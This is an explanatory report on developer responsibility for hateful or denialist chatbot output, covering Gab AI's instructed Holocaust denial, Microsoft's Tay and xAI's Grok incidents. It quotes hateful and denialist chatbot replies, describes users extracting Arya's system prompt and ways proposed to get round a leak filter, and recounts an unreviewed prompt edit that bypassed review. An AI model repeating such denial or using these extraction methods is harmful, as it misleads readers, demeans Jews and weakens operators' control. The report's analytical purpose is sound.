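# Developer responsibility for deliberately biased or hateful chatbot outputs

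## What makes a chatbot's bias deliberate

Most chatbots run on large language models, programs that write text using patterns learned from enormous collections of existing text. Some chatbots have produced hateful statements about groups of people or false statements about mass crimes, in a few cases because of a choice by the company behind them. Gab AI, the chatbot of a far-right social network, denied the Holocaust because its operator had instructed it to. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after xAI loosened its instructions. Several Chinese models avoid discussing crimes of the Chinese state or deny them. Who is responsible for such output depends a good deal on what caused it, which can be hard to establish because chatbots also make false statements about atrocities when nobody intends them to.

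### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) points out that the model tends to favour whatever interpretation prevails in its training data, which can include denialist writing.

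Developers steer a model in two main ways. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or ratings. It changes the weights, so its effects stay with the model wherever anyone runs it. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It leaves the weights alone, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes. It works because the model is continuing one long text, which contains the operator's instructions as well as the user's question. In compact form, the chatbot draws its answer from

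P(answer | system prompt, conversation; weights)

and different people control the terms. Training sets the weights, the operator writes the system prompt, and the user supplies one side of the conversation. A hateful answer can originate in any of them. Makhortykh and her or his colleagues' wider point bears on responsibility: a push towards a particular reading of history has to come from developers, explicitly, and without one the model falls back on its training data. A deliberate push therefore has an author, and often a written trace.

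The model maker trains a language model, and the operator builds a chatbot on it and writes the chatbot's standing instructions. "Developer" covers both. A platform, such as a social network, distributes the output to an audience, and the user talks to the chatbot. One company may fill several of these roles, but when different companies fill them, the operator's choices can matter a great deal. In September 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI's GPT models. Makhortykh and colleagues found moralising remarks in 20 to 25 per cent of Bing Chat's answers about wartime atrocities, and in more than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian. The two products used different versions of GPT, so Microsoft's modifications may explain only part of that gap.

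### Hate speech, denial and distortion

Hate speech has no single agreed definition in international law. In common use, it means expression that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, sex or some other part of their identity. Atrocity denial means claiming that a documented mass crime did not happen. Atrocity distortion means acknowledging that something happened but minimising it, excusing it or blaming the wrong people.

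For the Holocaust there is a more exact wording. The member countries of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted it by consensus in October 2013, and the United Nations General Assembly used it in a resolution of January 2022. It is not legally binding. Under IHRA's *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion*, denial includes casting doubt on the gas chambers, the mass shootings or the intention behind the genocide, as well as accusing Jews of inventing or exaggerating it for gain. Distortion takes five listed forms:

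- intentional efforts to excuse or minimise the Holocaust, including the part that collaborators played
- gross understatement of the number of victims, against reliable sources
- attempts to blame Jews for their own genocide
- statements that present the Holocaust as a good thing
- attempts to shift responsibility for the Nazi camps onto other nations or ethnic groups

Some of these entries specify a motive ("intentional efforts", "attempts"), but the one on gross understatement of the death toll does not. The European Jewish Congress explainer *What is Holocaust distortion and why is it a problem?* treats distortion as harmful whether it is intentional or unintentional. The term can therefore accurately describe a chatbot's answer without establishing whether anyone intended it. Distortion is also harder to notice than denial. Holocaust Educational Trust's *Distortion and Denial* says that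 denial is relatively easy to spot because it is an extreme view.

The historical record of the Holocaust is clear. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million European Jews in mass shootings, in gas chambers and through starvation and abuse. They shot around 33,000 people at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, in September 1941. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg documented Nazi crimes publicly after the war, and the Brandeis Center's *Holocaust Denial* notes that more evidence has emerged since. Deniers' arguments have changed less. *Holocaust og forvrengningen av et minne* (2026), by three Norwegian researchers, dates the claim that the German camps were not "really" extermination camps to 1945. Historians have repeatedly refuted it.

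### Five degrees of involvement

A developer can stand in quite different relations to a hateful or denialist answer.

| Developer's involvement | Example |
|---|---|
| The developer wanted the output | Gab instructed its chatbot to deny the Holocaust |
| The developer foresaw the output and took the risk | xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and in July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler |
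| An employee caused the output without authority | xAI gave this kind of explanation in May 2025, when Grok kept raising the false story of a "white genocide" in South Africa |
| The developer failed to prevent the output through carelessness | Microsoft released Tay in 2016 without adequate protection against users who fed it abuse |
| A government required the output | Chinese models evade questions about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, a subject that the state censors |

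The two Grok entries are provisional, because they depend on what xAI knew and on whether its own account is right.

When an instruction names the biased result, as at Gab, its text is nearly enough to prove that the bias was deliberate. A loosely worded instruction is weaker evidence, so the judgment also depends on what the developer had reason to expect, for example from its own tests or earlier incidents. An employee who makes an unauthorised change acts deliberately, and the company's share of the fault depends on who could edit the system prompt and who reviewed the edits. Output that a government required is also deliberate, even if the developer would rather not have produced it, though the pressure may reduce the developer's blame.

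A case can also move from one row to another. A company that did not foresee a hateful answer may have been careless. If it then learns of the answer and does not fix the cause, it has accepted the risk of another.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. The bot learned by analysing the tweets people sent it and incorporating their language, as the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) describes. Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, coordinated to flood it with offensive material. Within hours Tay had posted slurs and a tweet calling the Holocaust "made up". Koblentz-Stenzler's *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Microsoft took the bot down within 16 hours of its release. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's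 *Tay (chatbot)*.

Microsoft did not intend these outputs. Writing for the company, Peter Lee described its filters, user studies and stress tests, blamed a coordinated attack, and took full responsibility for not having foreseen the possibility. The remaining question is how much Microsoft could have foreseen.

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that developers of learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions, should expect surprising behaviour and prepare for it before release. Ordinary software runs on fixed code that somebody on the team understands, whereas the developers of learning software cannot know how it will behave once the public uses it. On this view, Microsoft needed only to recognise that it was exposing an unpredictable program, its chatbot Tay, to strangers. It did not need to foresee that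 4chan would attack, or how. The three ethicists had warned in 2008 that ignorance of an agent's future behaviour is itself an ethical lapse, and that those who train or deploy the agent share in that lapse.

They also say people should have monitored Tay closely enough, for at least the first 24 hours, to stop offensive tweets before anyone saw them. The attackers would then not have known whether they were succeeding. Tay posted some 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute, far more than a small team could read. But Microsoft chose that volume, and it could have run the bot more slowly or for a smaller audience.

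Tay's developers could have taken other precautions. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* notes that the team behind Xiaoice, Tay's Chinese counterpart, had measures to screen out objectionable material. It also quotes the bot-maker Parker Higgins as saying that one more line of code keeps a robot from using slurs. That line would block slurs, but it would not have caught Tay's tweet about the Holocaust, because "made up" is an ordinary phrase that amounts to denial only because of its subject.

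In Microsoft's defence, the company tested Tay and shut it down quickly, though Miller and colleagues say it is unclear whether Microsoft was reacting to the tweets or to the public outcry about them. According to the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, Microsoft accidentally released the bot again on 30 March while working on it. By then, a week after the first attack, the danger was foreseeable. Microsoft seems to have been careless throughout the episode, and the malice came mainly from users.

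Koblentz-Stenzler found parts of the far right citing "Tay's Law", the belief that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless its makers censor it. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, has argued similarly. Tay is poor evidence for this belief because it repeated what an organised group had fed it.

Most current chatbots do not learn from the public in this way. Their weights typically stay fixed while people talk to them, so one user's abuse affects only that user's conversation. If such a chatbot gives hateful answers to many unconnected people who asked ordinary questions, its users are unlikely to be the cause. The cause could be the developer's instructions or training choices, but it could also be a mistake.

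### Distortion that nobody intended

In "Routine Distortion", an article in the first issue of Digital Hate Review (September 2026), Mykola Makhortykh and Elizaveta Kuznetsova argue that too much of the attention goes to spectacular viral cases, such as fake photographs of concentration camps and the posts in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Meanwhile, everyday use of AI produces misrepresentations of the Holocaust that few people notice and that may not even meet the IHRA's criteria for distortion. Makhortykh (2026), in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, defines routine distortion as misrepresentation that no user prompted and that arises from inherent features of the technology, such as its tendency to hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people per country, 18.6 per cent of American respondents and 12.7 per cent of Germans said they had used chatbots to get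 information about the Holocaust.

The fullest evidence that a chatbot can distort the Holocaust without instructions to do so comes from an audit by Makhortykh and colleagues. In September 2023 they put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from expert historians. Even the best combination of chatbot and language matched the baseline only about half the time. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented details, including testimony from witnesses who never existed. One of Bard's answers limited Ukrainian participation in the killing of Jews to the Lviv pogrom of 1941, although local auxiliary police assisted German units in shootings across occupied Ukraine. None of the questions asked for invented or distorted answers. The researchers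 put each question only once, and all three products have changed greatly since, so the percentages are no guide to today's chatbots, but the audit still shows that uninstructed distortion is possible.

The problem persists. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It listed Julius Streicher as the author, though Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. It pointed her to a genuine reference in Goebbels' diary, but in a later session its output stated that no such reference existed. In a third session it gave her a link to a "scholarly resource" that was a neo-Nazi edition. Waddington, a historian, caught the errors because she already knew the material.

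Some chatbot errors about the Holocaust do not favour its perpetrators. Conspiracy Watch reports that ChatGPT described the Wannsee Protocol, the 1942 record of a meeting of Nazi leaders on the "Final Solution", as referring to gas chambers. The document plainly shows genocidal intent but does not mention gas chambers. This error overstates what the document contains, but it still gives deniers a false claim to refute.

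The direction of a chatbot's errors can help show whether its bias is deliberate. When the writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for libel, the English court found her charge that he had deliberately distorted evidence substantially true. Part of the judge's reasoning in 2000 was that Irving's errors consistently favoured Hitler, which one would not expect of honest mistakes. Waddington's errors point in no particular direction, and in the 2023 audit accuracy varied with the language of the question. This pattern suggests a program without enough good information.

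A consistent bias does not prove intent in a chatbot the way it might in a historian. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reports that Israeli researchers found popular chatbots tend to associate Jews with privilege and dominance, and less with warmth. That bias has a clear direction, but the researchers trace it to human prejudice, which a model can absorb from its training text without any instruction. Calling a chatbot's bias deliberate therefore requires evidence of its cause beyond the answer itself: the wording of a system prompt, the choice of fine-tuning data, or a record of what the developer knew.

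Unintended distortion can still be careless. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that developers make chatbots decline questions for which they lack sufficient information, though a refusal also leaves the user without the history. Developers can now read detailed audits of these failures, and a company that ignores the audits will find it harder each year to say that it did not foresee further failures.

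## How Gab AI was instructed to deny the Holocaust

Andrew Torba, a software engineer, founded the social network Gab in 2016 because he believed that larger networks suppressed conservative views. In October 2018, a man posted an antisemitic message on Gab just before he murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. INACH's *Antisemitism on Gab* (2025), by the World Jewish Congress and the volunteer monitoring group Fighting Online Antisemitism, reports that Gab's terms of service promise no action against hate speech that is legal in the United States.

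In January 2024 the company opened Gab AI, a site where people talk to "characters", each a chatbot with its own name and persona. According to INACH, it launched 91 of them, and Wired magazine reported the same number in February.

One of Gab's chatbots was Adolf Hitler, whom the site described as a "German politician". Gab gave users four questions to start with, including how he had improved life for German families and why so many people hated him. Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reports that the chatbot's answer to why people hated him said, in part, that the Jews "brought this upon themselves". Users write the questions for most chatbots, but here Gab also wrote some, and it chose ones that invited a favourable portrait of Hitler.

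Gab labelled some characters as parody, but INACH notes that Hitler was not among them. The Hitler character denied the Holocaust and presented Hitler as the victim of a conspiracy. A faithful imitation of Hitler would not have produced this denial. He threatened "the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe" in a speech to the Reichstag in January 1939, and he reminded audiences of the threat while the killing was going on. Holocaust denial is largely the work of people who came after him and wanted to clear his name.

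The default character, Arya, is better evidence of what Gab wanted because it was the site's general assistant, not a historical figure. Wired reported that Arya would list its instructions, including one on the Holocaust. On 15 April 2024, a forum user called mozz got Arya to print them again and posted the full text.

There are good reasons to accept the text as genuine, even though it comes from an anonymous forum post and a chatbot asked for its instructions may invent some. Several readers of the post repeated the request, some of them expecting to expose a hoax, and got the same wording. The text also included the date and the time to the second. A model has no clock, so that information must have come from text that Gab's software placed before the conversation. If the text is genuine, Gab was still using the Holocaust instruction about two months after Wired had publicised it.

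### What each kind of instruction did

Arya's instructions run to a few hundred words in no obvious order. They fall into five groups by function.

| Function | What Gab wrote, in brief | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned identity | Arya is a "noble assistant" that writes from a human point of view | Keeps one persona throughout and hides the fact that a program is writing |
| Asserted beliefs | Arya thinks the Holocaust "narrative" is exaggerated, and has set opinions on vaccines, climate, race and the 2020 US election | Settles the conclusion before anyone asks |
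| Licensed topics | "Alternative perspectives" and unpopular opinions are welcome | Makes fringe claims likelier material for an answer |
| Required vocabulary | Arya uses BC and AD for dates, and does not call a question antisemitic or racist | Takes away words that could warn the reader |
| Orders not to refuse or qualify | Arya must "never refuse", and must avoid words such as "however" | Closes the usual ways out of a hateful answer |

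Only one sentence of Gab's instructions mentions the Holocaust, and it would probably have worked less well alone. When a model with ordinary safety training is told to express a false belief, it often states the belief and then corrects it, for example by saying that some people think this, but historians have shown otherwise. Gab's instructions make such corrections harder by banning warnings and the words "however" and "but". They also limit answers to one or two paragraphs unless the user wants more, which leaves little room for evidence.

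Calling the Holocaust "exaggerated" is milder than saying it never happened, but under the IHRA definition Arya's line is still either denial or distortion, depending on how the bot elaborates on it. Historians based the death toll of about six million on German records, deportation lists and population counts from before and after the war, so it is not a "narrative".

Gab contradicted itself by calling Arya "unbiased" and "impartial" and asking it for several viewpoints on every subject, then giving it a list of fixed opinions. Readers of mozz's post found this funny, and one suggested that Gab had pasted together passages by different people. The call for impartiality does not cancel out the stated belief about the Holocaust, because it is vague enough to fit almost any answer. It can still affect how the bot describes itself, and a user who asks Arya whether it is neutral will quite likely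 read that it is.

### Why the model follows an asserted belief

Gab used a system prompt to instruct Gab AI to deny the Holocaust. System prompts are routine, and operators often hide them from users, as Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media. Microsoft used one to instruct Sydney, a chatbot it released in 2023, to keep its answers short and not to reproduce song lyrics.

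Since the model builds its answer token by token, the probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor for each token. If s is the system prompt, q the user's question, w the weights and t₁, t₂ and so on the tokens of the answer, then

P(answer | s, q; w) = P(t₁ | s, q; w) × P(t₂ | s, q, t₁; w) × P(t₃ | s, q, t₁, t₂; w) × …

The system prompt s appears in every factor, which means the model computes how likely each word is given that this text came first. This is called conditioning. When the prompt describes a speaker who thinks the Holocaust is exaggerated, words that such a speaker would use become more probable. Model makers strengthen the effect when they train a model to follow instructions, since they reward it for doing what the operator asks in the prompt.

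The answer's opening also affects what follows, because the model continues from the text it has already written. If the first sentence casts doubt on the death toll, a consistent continuation casts more doubt. A qualifier such as "however" could reverse that direction, so banning qualifiers affects the answer's content as well as its tone.

How far an instruction moves the answer depends on where the model started. A simple way to express this is in odds, the probability of a denying answer divided by the probability of any other:

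odds with the instruction = odds without it × shift

In a hypothetical example, a model would deny the Holocaust in one of every thousand answers without the instruction, and the instruction multiplies the odds by 10,000. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 10 to 1, so the model now denies it in roughly 91 per cent of answers. If a second model's maker had trained it harder against denial, so that it would do so only once in a million answers, the same shift would raise its rate to about 1 per cent. In reality the shift would also differ between models, but the example shows why identical instructions can produce reliable denial from one model and almost none from another. This is also a reason for all the supporting lines about refusals and caveats, which an operator would not need if stating a belief were enough.

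### Where the method breaks

The system prompt has two weaknesses from the operator's point of view, and both come from the fact that it is only text.

First, the model can repeat its system prompt, because any text that can influence an answer can also be copied into it. Arya's users got it to do this with very little ingenuity. Commenters under mozz's post suggested that an operator could compare each answer with the system prompt and block any that match, or have a second model check. Others pointed out that a user could then ask for the text backwards or in a simple code. The published prompt doesn't include an instruction to keep it secret, so Gab seems not to have tried even the most basic protection.

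The second weakness is that the instructions do not change the model's weights, so the model retains what it learned about history and medicine in training. Forum users found that Arya sometimes ignored Gab's instructions. When asked about transgender people, it began by calling itself an AI, which Gab had forbidden, and then wrote about them respectfully. When one user told it to disregard the instruction on vaccines and then asked its view, it replied that it had no personal opinions and recommended research. Wired found other Gab characters that denounced the company and its owner. Most likely, Gab's instructions for those characters did not cover what they were asked, so the model relied on its training.

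These failures do not excuse Gab. A developer can intend a result without getting it every time, and Arya's occasional accurate answers reflect the underlying model rather than Gab's intent. The failures do make it harder for outsiders to test such a bot, since a single mild answer proves very little.

One commenter, who had written instructions like Gab AI's for a game, estimated that the work takes one person a few hours, whereas building a custom model is prohibitively expensive. A company with few engineers can therefore make a capable chatbot deny the Holocaust, provided someone else has already built the model.

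### What remains unknown about the model

Gab has not said which model Arya runs on. The instructions state that Arya is "not a GPT-4 architecture", GPT-4 being OpenAI's leading model at the time. An operator might write that to conceal its use of GPT-4, or equally to correct a different model that kept misstating its own origin, a common fault in models trained on ChatGPT's output.

It is also unclear whether Gab changed the model's weights. *Gab AI*, by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes the model as trained on posts from Gab but acknowledges that there is no public information about how it was trained or fine-tuned. These statements cannot both be established facts. Combat Antisemitism Movement, another advocacy group, also calls Gab AI "trained to deny the Holocaust". Critics often use "trained" loosely for anything a developer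 does to a chatbot, and the April 2024 text documents instructions. Arya dropped its assigned opinions easily, which suggests that Gab had done little or no fine-tuning by then, though a company can both instruct and fine-tune a model.

This gap hardly affects Gab's own responsibility, because the company wrote the instruction regardless of which model received it. It matters a good deal for the unnamed supplier, because a company renting Gab access to its model could have cut Gab off, while the maker of an open-weight model cannot do that once people have downloaded it.

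### From Gab's own site to X

For its first year and a half, Gab AI mostly reached people who sought it out. That changed on 12 July 2025, when Gab invited users of X (formerly Twitter) to tag its account in posts to get a reply from the bot. Four days earlier, Grok, which also replies to posts that tag it on X, had caused an uproar by praising Hitler. Combat Antisemitism Movement reports that Torba had called Grok's antisemitic statements "glorious" and "true".

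Blue Square Alliance Against Hate found that people had tagged Gab AI in over 92,000 posts within a few weeks. Gab AI had replied to 62 per cent of them, or more than 56,000, and the posts had drawn over 9 million impressions (appearances on a user's screen). That is around 160 impressions per reply, so most replies had a small audience. By comparison, people had tagged Grok in more than 44 million posts since March.

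About a quarter of Gab AI's posts fell within the group's tracking of antisemitism, Jewish culture and Israel, and "Israel" was the bot's third most common word. Both figures reflect the subjects discussed, not how many posts were hateful, and those subjects depend partly on what users ask. The individual replies are more damning. In some, the bot disputed that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. Combat Antisemitism Movement found it endorsing the blood libel, a medieval fabrication that Jews murder Christian children, which for centuries served as a pretext for killing Jews. Gab's account also invited such questions by publishing posts that asked people for their favourite conspiracy theory and for a piece of history they thought untrue.

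The bot on X in 2025 may not have run on the instructions of April 2024, which Gab could have rewritten many times. But the company's purpose had not obviously changed. In a promotional email after the Grok incident, quoted by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, Torba wrote that Arya worked in this uncensored way "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature". The Jerusalem Post reported that a later study found Gab "maintains an ecosystem of AI tools that actively promote antisemitism".

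Uncensored AI, which two entrepreneurs founded in Omaha in 2023, markets itself in terms similar to Gab's, though no connection between the two has been reported. In June 2026 the broadcaster Euronews asked it whether the Holocaust was real (Thomas and Schumann, 2026, *Uncensored AI*). It answered that the Holocaust was a lie, that nobody had found gas chambers at Auschwitz, and that Hitler had wanted only to deport the Jews to Madagascar. In fact, German forces murdered about 1.1 million people at Auschwitz, roughly a million of them Jews, most of them in gas chambers whose ruins are still there. German officials did draw up a Madagascar plan in 1940, but they abandoned it, and by the end of 1941 the mass murder had begun.

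Uncensored AI sometimes gave Thomas and Schumann a thoughtful answer to a question that had earlier produced a conspiracy theory. Its outputs are at least as bad as Arya's, and its marketing gives reason for suspicion. But without the system prompt or some account of the training, it is hard to tell whether the company asked for denial or only removed the safeguards and let the model produce what it would. Gab's instruction, by contrast, is written in Arya's system prompt.

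### Torba's defence

In January 2023, a year before the launch, Torba wrote in a post that Gab had been experimenting with the available AI systems and that "every single one is skewed", according to Thalen's *‘Based AI’*. He called their outlook "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic". (The Talmud is a central text of Jewish law, so the phrase blames Jews for the supposed bias.) He argued that Christians should build their own AI that followed historical and biblical truth, since the other side already had theirs.

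At its strongest, the defence of Gab is that every chatbot carries its maker's bias, because people choose the training text, rate the answers and write the instructions. The large companies present their choices as neutral safety measures, while Gab is open about having a viewpoint. Torba advertises Arya as the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing quadrant of a political test. People who dislike that viewpoint can use another chatbot, and plenty of people want this one. INACH recounts that when Gab's users complained in 2024 that the company was wasting money on an unfiltered chatbot, Torba answered that it was profitable and in demand. American law also protects a great deal of offensive speech.

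Much of Torba's first premise is true. Every model reflects its makers' choices, and he is entitled to build one that favours conservative policies or Christian teaching. But this does not justify Holocaust denial, because the number of Jews whom Nazi Germany murdered is a matter of evidence, unlike a preference for lower taxes, on which informed people differ. That evidence includes the perpetrators' own documents, and courts and historians had tested it decades before anyone built a chatbot. It therefore does not depend on the preferences of AI companies, and it counters any reply from Torba that the accepted history is itself a product of liberal bias.

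The claim to openness is weaker still. Gab advertised Arya as right-wing, but its instructions call the bot impartial and forbid it to admit that it is an AI. The list of beliefs became public only because the bot leaked it. As for demand, people who visit Gab's site and pick a character have at least made a choice. But people who see Gab AI's reply under a stranger's post on X did not choose to use the bot and may well not know who made it, and Jews did not agree to be the subject of its answers.

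Extremism researchers were more worried about how people might use the bots. Adam Hadley, director of the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremism online, told Wired that the "weaponization of these rudimentary chatbots" was already a reality, with possible uses from radicalisation to propaganda. He also called for content moderation backed by legislation, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention*. He told The Times that the Gab chatbots were "a clear security threat", a comment Tech Against Terrorism also reproduces. Both remarks date from February 2024, within weeks of the launch. They are an expert's forecasts of what such tools could do and do not identify anyone whom a Gab character had radicalised.

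Torba has tended to treat criticism as persecution. When the World Jewish Congress published its findings on Gab, he called the report "bogus" and wrote of an operation to turn Gab's business partners against the company, Daily Dot reported. The evidence most awkward for his defence is his own remark, made while promoting Gab AI in July 2025 and quoted by Combat Antisemitism Movement, that most people accept "whatever the AI model tells them". He may be overstating this, but someone who thinks it, and whose company has told its chatbot to treat the Holocaust as exaggerated, expects users to believe that the Holocaust was exaggerated.

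## How loosely worded instructions led Grok to hateful posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok publicly praised Hitler. The instructions xAI later blamed did not mention Jews, Hitler or the Holocaust, whereas Gab had told its chatbot what to conclude about the Holocaust. This was the third and worst of five Grok episodes between February 2025 and March 2026. At least part of the instructions became public for the first three, but little is available for the last two besides the posts themselves.

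xAI launched Grok in November 2023. Its founder, Elon Musk, wanted an alternative to chatbots that he considers left-leaning. On his social network X, anyone can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, usually of fewer than 450 characters, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The reply depends partly on text by strangers, because the model reads earlier posts in the thread as well as the operator's instructions. xAI made the model and wrote the instructions, and from March 2025 it also owned the platform, so there was no outside supplier to share the blame.

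### February 2025: a filter on sources

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found an instruction in its displayed reasoning to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had changed the system prompt. He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture and had thought the change would help. He added that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation.

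The episode showed that one person could rewrite the instructions of a very public chatbot and that users might notice before the company did, though this output was neither hateful nor denialist. Unlike Gab's, this instruction was to leave out certain evidence, and the model drew its conclusion from the rest.

Some outsiders doubted that removing the line had solved the problem. In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as fine-tuning. A routine model update could have had the same effect. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about such controls too.

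### May 2025: "white genocide" and the Holocaust death toll

Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone modified the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about a baseball pitcher's pay, a small dog and Qatari investment. In one reply, it described the genocide as something "which I am instructed to accept as real". There is no evidence that South Africa has organised or sponsored killings of white farmers. Farm murders are part of a high rate of violent crime that affects South Africans of every race.

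xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company, the change broke its policies and bypassed its code review. It promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, set up round-the-clock monitoring and publish its prompts. It did not name the person responsible.

The researcher Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to print what it presented as the exact instruction. The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial* (2025) reproduces the text, which told Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, call for more "primary data" and remain "skeptical of mainstream narratives" that dismissed the claim. Grok could have invented some of this, but the text fits both Grok's replies and xAI's description.

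Tufekci thinks the author wanted a narrow answer to questions about South Africa but worded the opening badly, so the instruction applied to every query, which would explain the dog example. However, the same text includes an instruction to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated", which seems less like a mistake. Either the author wanted the claim in every answer, or the model added that phrase when it printed the text.

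On 15 May, a user asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the figure of about six million, attributed it to records "often cited by mainstream sources", and expressed doubt "without primary evidence, as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide. Primary evidence does exist, including a January 1943 telegram in which the SS officer Hermann Höfle reported that 1,274,166 people had arrived at four camps in occupied Poland by the end of 1942.

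The reply is worded much like the instruction about South Africa, as both refer to the "mainstream" and call for primary material. The Decoder suggests that Grok applied the instruction's general scepticism to a subject its author had probably not considered, and this seems the best explanation. A prompt that describes a speaker who distrusts accepted accounts of one subject makes distrustful sentences more likely on other subjects, and nothing in the instruction limited the distrust to South Africa.

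xAI did not say whether the two outputs were connected. Grok's own replies blamed a "programming error" and "a rogue employee's action", and some headlines treated this as an explanation. But a chatbot has no knowledge of who did what inside the company, and it can assemble such an answer from posts about the affair. By 18 May it was again giving the six million figure as well documented.

Critics of the "unauthorized" explanation pointed out that Musk himself had promoted the same claim about South Africa, that this was the second unapproved edit in three months, and that both edits suited his interests or views. In xAI's favour, the result was so clumsy and embarrassing to the company that it is hard to imagine careful managers approving it.

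### July 2025: sixteen hours

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Four days later, Grok commented on an X account that had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". The account used the name Cindy Steinberg and was apparently run by a troll. Grok singled out the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". In a further reply, it recommended rounding people up and using "camps and worse".

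Those are the methods by which Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered six million Jews. Recommending them as effective is Holocaust distortion under the IHRA definition, which includes presenting the Holocaust as a good thing. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and wrote detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him.

xAI published an account of the cause within days, along with an apology. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, it changed some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares the text the model receives. The change reactivated a set of old instructions that the company had retired but not deleted, and the software appended them to the prompt. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. At about 3:13 pm they switched off Grok's replies on X, a little over 16 hours after the change.

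The appended text consisted of eleven short lines, most of them unremarkable. Grok was to reply in the language of the post, for example, and to admit when it was guessing. To find out which lines mattered, xAI ran ablations: it removed parts of the instructions and reran the test to see what changed. It blamed three lines:

- one telling Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct"
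- one telling it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- one telling it to reply "just like a human", be engaging and not repeat what the post had already said

### How the lines combined

An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is friendly, but it leads the chatbot to reply in a hateful tone when the post is hateful. A model with ordinary safety training would still tend to refuse or object, but the first line worked against that tendency by treating the risk of offence as something to ignore. The third line may have made the replies worse, because a reply that must match a hostile post without repeating it has to add something new. xAI concluded that the lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

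The effect can be put in odds, as with Gab. Suppose that without these lines Grok would write something hateful in one of every 100,000 replies. In a hateful thread, the order to match the tone multiplies the odds by 100, and the licence to offend multiplies them by 100 again:

odds with both lines = odds with neither × 100 × 100

The rate rises to about 9 per cent with both lines, compared with about 0.1 per cent with only one. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how two instructions that each pass a test can fail together, and why a test that uses only polite posts would miss the problem.

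They also affect how to read an ablation. Removing either line cuts the rate from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so each line seems to account for almost the whole problem. xAI's finding is therefore compatible with each line being fairly safe alone. The company gave no rates and did not say how many threads it replayed, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed.

Grok's own posts probably contributed too. Once it had written "every damn time", that phrase was part of the thread, and Grok's next reply had to match a tone it had helped set.

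### The published line and the hidden ones

Early news coverage mostly blamed a different instruction. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had added two lines to Grok's published prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on the evening of 8 July.

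This resembles the line that xAI later blamed, but it is conditional and concerns claims, whereas the retired line approved of giving offence as such. Willison noticed that the retired wording appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Reading every published version would therefore not have revealed the text xAI blamed, which seriously limits publication as a safeguard.

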